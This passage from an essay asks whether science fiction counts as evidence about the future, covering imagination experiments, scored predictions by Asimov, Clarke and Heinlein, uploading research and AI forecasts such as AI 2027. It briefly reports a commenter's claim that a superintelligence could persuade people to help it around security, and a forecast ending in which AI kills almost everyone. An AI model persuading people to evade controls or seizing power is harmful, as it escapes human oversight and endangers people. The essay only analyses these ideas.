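
or about 11 per cent. With twenty such details it would be about 1 per cent. Real details are often connected, since a country that allows brain scanning may also be more inclined to let the scans run. That makes the whole story likelier than the simple multiplication suggests, but it can never be more probable than its least probable detail.

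People tend to find a story more likely when it has more details, because details make it more vivid and help its events make sense. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone.

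Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but that reduction applies only to the story as a whole. A reader who finishes *Permutation City* and concludes that somebody will upload a person one day doesn't have to believe that Durham or his girlfriend will exist, or that the novel is right about the price of computing in 2045. The probability of her conclusion is the total for every way uploading could happen. A novel is a poor guide to that total because it describes one way in detail and leaves out the others, as well as the ways uploading might fail.

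### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 students in the autumn of 1976, before the American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated him as more likely to win than the others did. They had learned nothing new about either man, and according to Kitzmann and Mistele in *The Availability Heuristic*, they knew the scenario was hypothetical.

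In a second experiment, 93 students imagined their university's champion football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman had described, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it had no further effect.

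Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found the same pattern with more personal events in 1982. People who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think it more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who were asked to imagine enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later than those who only received information about it. Such experiments rarely require people to decide whether to spend money, as this one did. But the result can't show whether imagining cable made the homeowners want it more or just made it easier to picture having it.

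A novel keeps a reader imagining the same future for hours. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested how repeatedly imagining an event affects how plausible it seems, using thirty students in Boston. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects. The researchers combined these at random into sets, such as a friend, a ballpark and a phone, and the student imagined a happy, unhappy or neutral event involving each set. The next day, students imagined half the events three more times. After a short break, they went through all the events once more and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

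Repetition raised the average plausibility rating from 2.47 to 2.81 for happy events and from 2.27 to 2.77 for unhappy ones. For neutral events, the rise from 2.66 to 2.79 could easily have been chance. Students whose ratings rose most also tended to find the repeated events more arousing, easier to imagine and more detailed. If the same effect applies to uploading, "White Christmas" could make it seem more plausible just as "San Junipero" could, since the effect was at least as large for unhappy events as for happy ones.

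These were small everyday events, though, and the students rated them minutes after imagining them. Even after repetition, the average ratings stayed below the scale's midpoint. The effect may largely disappear over a longer period, since the Americans in Brewer and Cuddy's survey who watched the most science fiction were not clearly more likely than others to expect uploading.

How hard a future is to imagine also seems to affect how likely people think it is. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in which some people recalled six occasions when they had been assertive and others recalled twelve. The second group remembered more examples but considered themselves less assertive, apparently because the last few were hard to find. Most people who try to picture life as software will get stuck fairly soon, and may take this as a sign that it will never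 happen. Egan has already worked out details such as breakfast, pedestrians and visits from relatives. By saving readers that effort, he may make uploading seem more likely without bringing the technology any closer.

### Ideas worth checking

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and regular LessWrong contributor, accepts that fiction provides little evidence but thinks it can still provide insight. In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), Dai describes several insights from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* that greatly influenced Dai's life. One main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given some probability. People can learn from Vinge in this way because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they have not already thought of every hypothesis.

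If someone gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A person who has never thought of an idea is in much the same position, since she won't recognise evidence for it when she sees it. If a novel gets her to consider the idea, even at odds of a thousand to one against, later evidence can raise the probability she gives it.

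That later evidence has to come from outside the novel. One of Dai's insights concerned computer security, and a commenter objected that even perfectly secure computers wouldn't stop a superintelligence, because it could persuade people to help it. Neither of them can settle the dispute by checking what happens in the novel. Another reader learned from *Terminator 2* what it would mean for a machine to pursue a goal with complete efficiency, then noticed that such a machine would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear shot, which would have ended the film. That reader kept the idea without relying on the plot, which is roughly what Dai recommends.

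One commenter felt that *1984* offered an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided that it had mostly made them paranoid. Another objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, because storytellers look for settings that will entertain. Someone replied that most people would never have come across the ideas if they had waited for serious studies.

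*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), by the LessWrong contributor Gyrodiot, suggests another benefit. Gyrodiot's reactions to imagined disasters influence real decisions. A fire drill works similarly, but its planners try to choose a likely fire.

Yudkowsky worries that stories narrow the possibilities readers consider, which is the opposite of the effect Dai describes. He thinks the greatest harm in borrowing other people's imaginations is that readers stop using their own, because the remembered story comes to mind first and feels like an answer. Both effects are believable, since reading Banks will give more possibilities to someone who had never thought about superintelligence but may leave fewer for someone who was about to think hard about it.

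An author's choices can also be weak evidence in the ordinary sense, since some authors know a lot about their subject. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that Vinge's decision to cripple Tunç may or may not have reflected Vinge's best forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-informed novelist has a 95 per cent chance of writing about uploading if it is feasible and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't, because it makes a good story either way. A reader who gave uploading a 30 per cent chance of being feasible should raise her estimate to about 34 per cent on learning that the novelist wrote about it. An essay explaining the novelist's reasons would be far more useful, because the reader could check them.

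### How the authors' own predictions turned out

Some science fiction writers did make predictions in essays and interviews. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he asked the research firm Arb Research to score the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right.

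Arb's researchers collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology or its effects. They marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. The table shows how many of the predictions for at least thirty years ahead came true, leaving out the ambiguous ones.

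| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents and books on phone screens, but he wrongly expected much ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. One of Heinlein's predictions about the common cold was bound to be right, because he said in one place that it would still have no cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

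In the project's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) calls the results not great but not terrible. Getting fewer than half right isn't necessarily worse than tossing a coin, because the writers also had to come up with the predictions, such as a phone that displays books. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear standard for a good score.

The scores also depend heavily on who does the scoring. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil rated a list of his predictions 86 per cent accurate, but the programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and rated it 7 per cent. Luu scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. In Luu's view, the worst forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject and never studied their mistakes, while the better ones knew a field in depth. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions.

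All of the Big Three were more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about everything else. In Arb's figures, their combined predictions were right about 51 per cent of the time on technology alone and about 35 per cent of the time on the rest, which covers how technology would affect the economy and culture. Novels about life after uploading are mostly about these effects.

Arb's researchers never scored the fiction, which would be hard to do because nobody can tell from a novel which details the author believed in. According to Big Issue, Asimov denied having any gift for prophecy and recalled a story in which he predicted that nobody would ever climb Everest. The story was published seven months after two people had climbed it. Banks's essay about the Culture is more helpful here than his novels because he says in it which parts he took seriously.

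### Copies and Minds in 2026

In *Permutation City*, a Boston neurosurgeon runs the first conscious Copy in 2024. In October 2024, real researchers published a map of the neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. In 2025, another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex.

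A map of this kind is also much less than an upload. It shows which neurons connect to which, but not everything about how strongly they affect one another or how they change as the animal learns. Researchers have used the fly map to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted which neurons make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. But scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm in 1986, and decades of attempts to reproduce the worm's behaviour from its wiring had only partial success. Nobody has emulated a whole mouse or human brain.

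None of this shows that uploading is impossible, and Egan wasn't trying to get the date right. AI already does much of the tracing of neurons in brain images, so further progress in AI may well speed up uploading research. But Egan seems to have been wrong about whether uploading or AI programming would come first. In his 2050, long after the first Copies, one of the main characters is a freelance programmer looking for work. In the real world, AI could already write software when uploading research had only got as far as the fly brain.

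Banks's Minds seem somewhat less remote than they did when he died in 2013. In his novels, a Hub can talk to everyone on its Orbital at once, and companies now run enough copies of their AI models to talk to many millions of people. The best models solve mathematical problems that nearly all of those people could not. But no AI yet runs a whole society, and unlike a Mind, which belongs to nobody, existing systems belong to companies that charge for their use and can switch them off.

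People also build AI differently than the novels describe. In Banks's account, AIs design new AIs to want certain things, and this generally works. Today's developers train a model on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust its behaviour, but they can't reliably predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested. Banks was right to expect capable machines, but many people who weren't novelists expected them too.

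### Dismissing a forecast because it sounds like fiction

Someone who has learned not to treat stories as evidence may go too far and treat them as evidence against whatever they describe. H. G. Wells complained in his 1890s essay "The Extinction of Man" that if an author wrote a tale about human extinction, which he considered a sober probability, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. Science fiction writers have imagined so many futures that nearly any real one will resemble something they wrote, so a forecast's resemblance to fiction is almost no evidence about whether it is right.

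A recent example is *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock. Mock says that people who warn of an AI catastrophe have almost always been wrong, and compares their thinking to Harry Potter fan fiction, a genre Yudkowsky has written in.

There is a good argument behind the insult. Mock thinks such forecasters treat politicians as game pieces who will respond sensibly, and leave out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. Anyone defending a particular forecast should have to show that it allows for these. But omitting them would be just as serious a fault in an economist's model, and a forecast that included them would be no less accurate because its author also wrote fantasy.

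The claim that the forecasts were nearly all wrong fits poorly with what has happened in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

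Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd made a larger mistake in a March 2025 article, which many people accused of falling for the companies' hype. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September.

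Todd's results show that a forecast can sound like science fiction and still be too cautious, but they don't vindicate the novelists, whose books Todd didn't score. Some of the company leaders whose forecasts came closest admire Banks, but they also knew what their laboratories were working on and had billions of dollars to spend on building it. Eighteen months is also a short period to judge by.

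They also concern what AI can do more than how it changes people's lives. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania agrees that those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but asks where the growth, the lost jobs and the radical changes to daily life are. These effects may take longer, and the Big Three also found them harder to predict than the inventions. Still, someone who accepts that AI will soon be extremely capable needs a separate argument for expecting anything like the Culture.

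### A story with numbers attached

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years written partly as a forecast. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, they argue that AI systems will soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves, extremely accelerating science and economic growth. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month, with spies and arguments in the White House. It has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and another in which the company slows down in time and humans stay in control.

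Every objection to novels also applies to this story. It contains far more than ten details, so the chance that all of them come true is practically zero. Both endings are dramatic, and vividly imagining the first may be enough to make a reader find it more plausible. When the story appeared, some of its authors already expected events to take longer than they do in it.

But Kokotajlo and his colleagues also published estimates that people can examine without the story. Their model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The model relies on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they would take a person. Unlike the opening chapters of *Diaspora*, the model allows a critic to object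 that long coding tasks are a poor guide to research, or to change that assumption and see how far the date moves.

The estimates have changed as evidence came in. Kokotajlo had given the automated coder an even chance of arriving by late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028, and the group noted that it had promised to update in both directions. Its next update, later in 2026, brought the dates forward only slightly, though the group had improved its model and felt somewhat more confident.

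The change in November 2026 was much larger. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development a great deal. Until then, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

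Estimates that move so far in a few months can't have been very precise, and one laboratory is a narrow basis for a prediction about the world. A sceptic could reasonably ask how the group measured the speed-up, but the sceptic at least knows what to ask. The range shows how much the authors disagree, which is hard to do in a story where only one thing can happen next. Over many predictions, people can also check whether events that such forecasters call 60 per cent likely happen about six times in ten.

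The story hasn't changed since 2025, and many people will remember the spies better than the percentages. For them it works much like a novel, except that they can soon compare it with events. By the end of 2027 everyone will know whether AI has replaced the best AI researchers. *Diaspora* begins in 2975, so nobody now alive is likely to find out whether Egan was right about that year.
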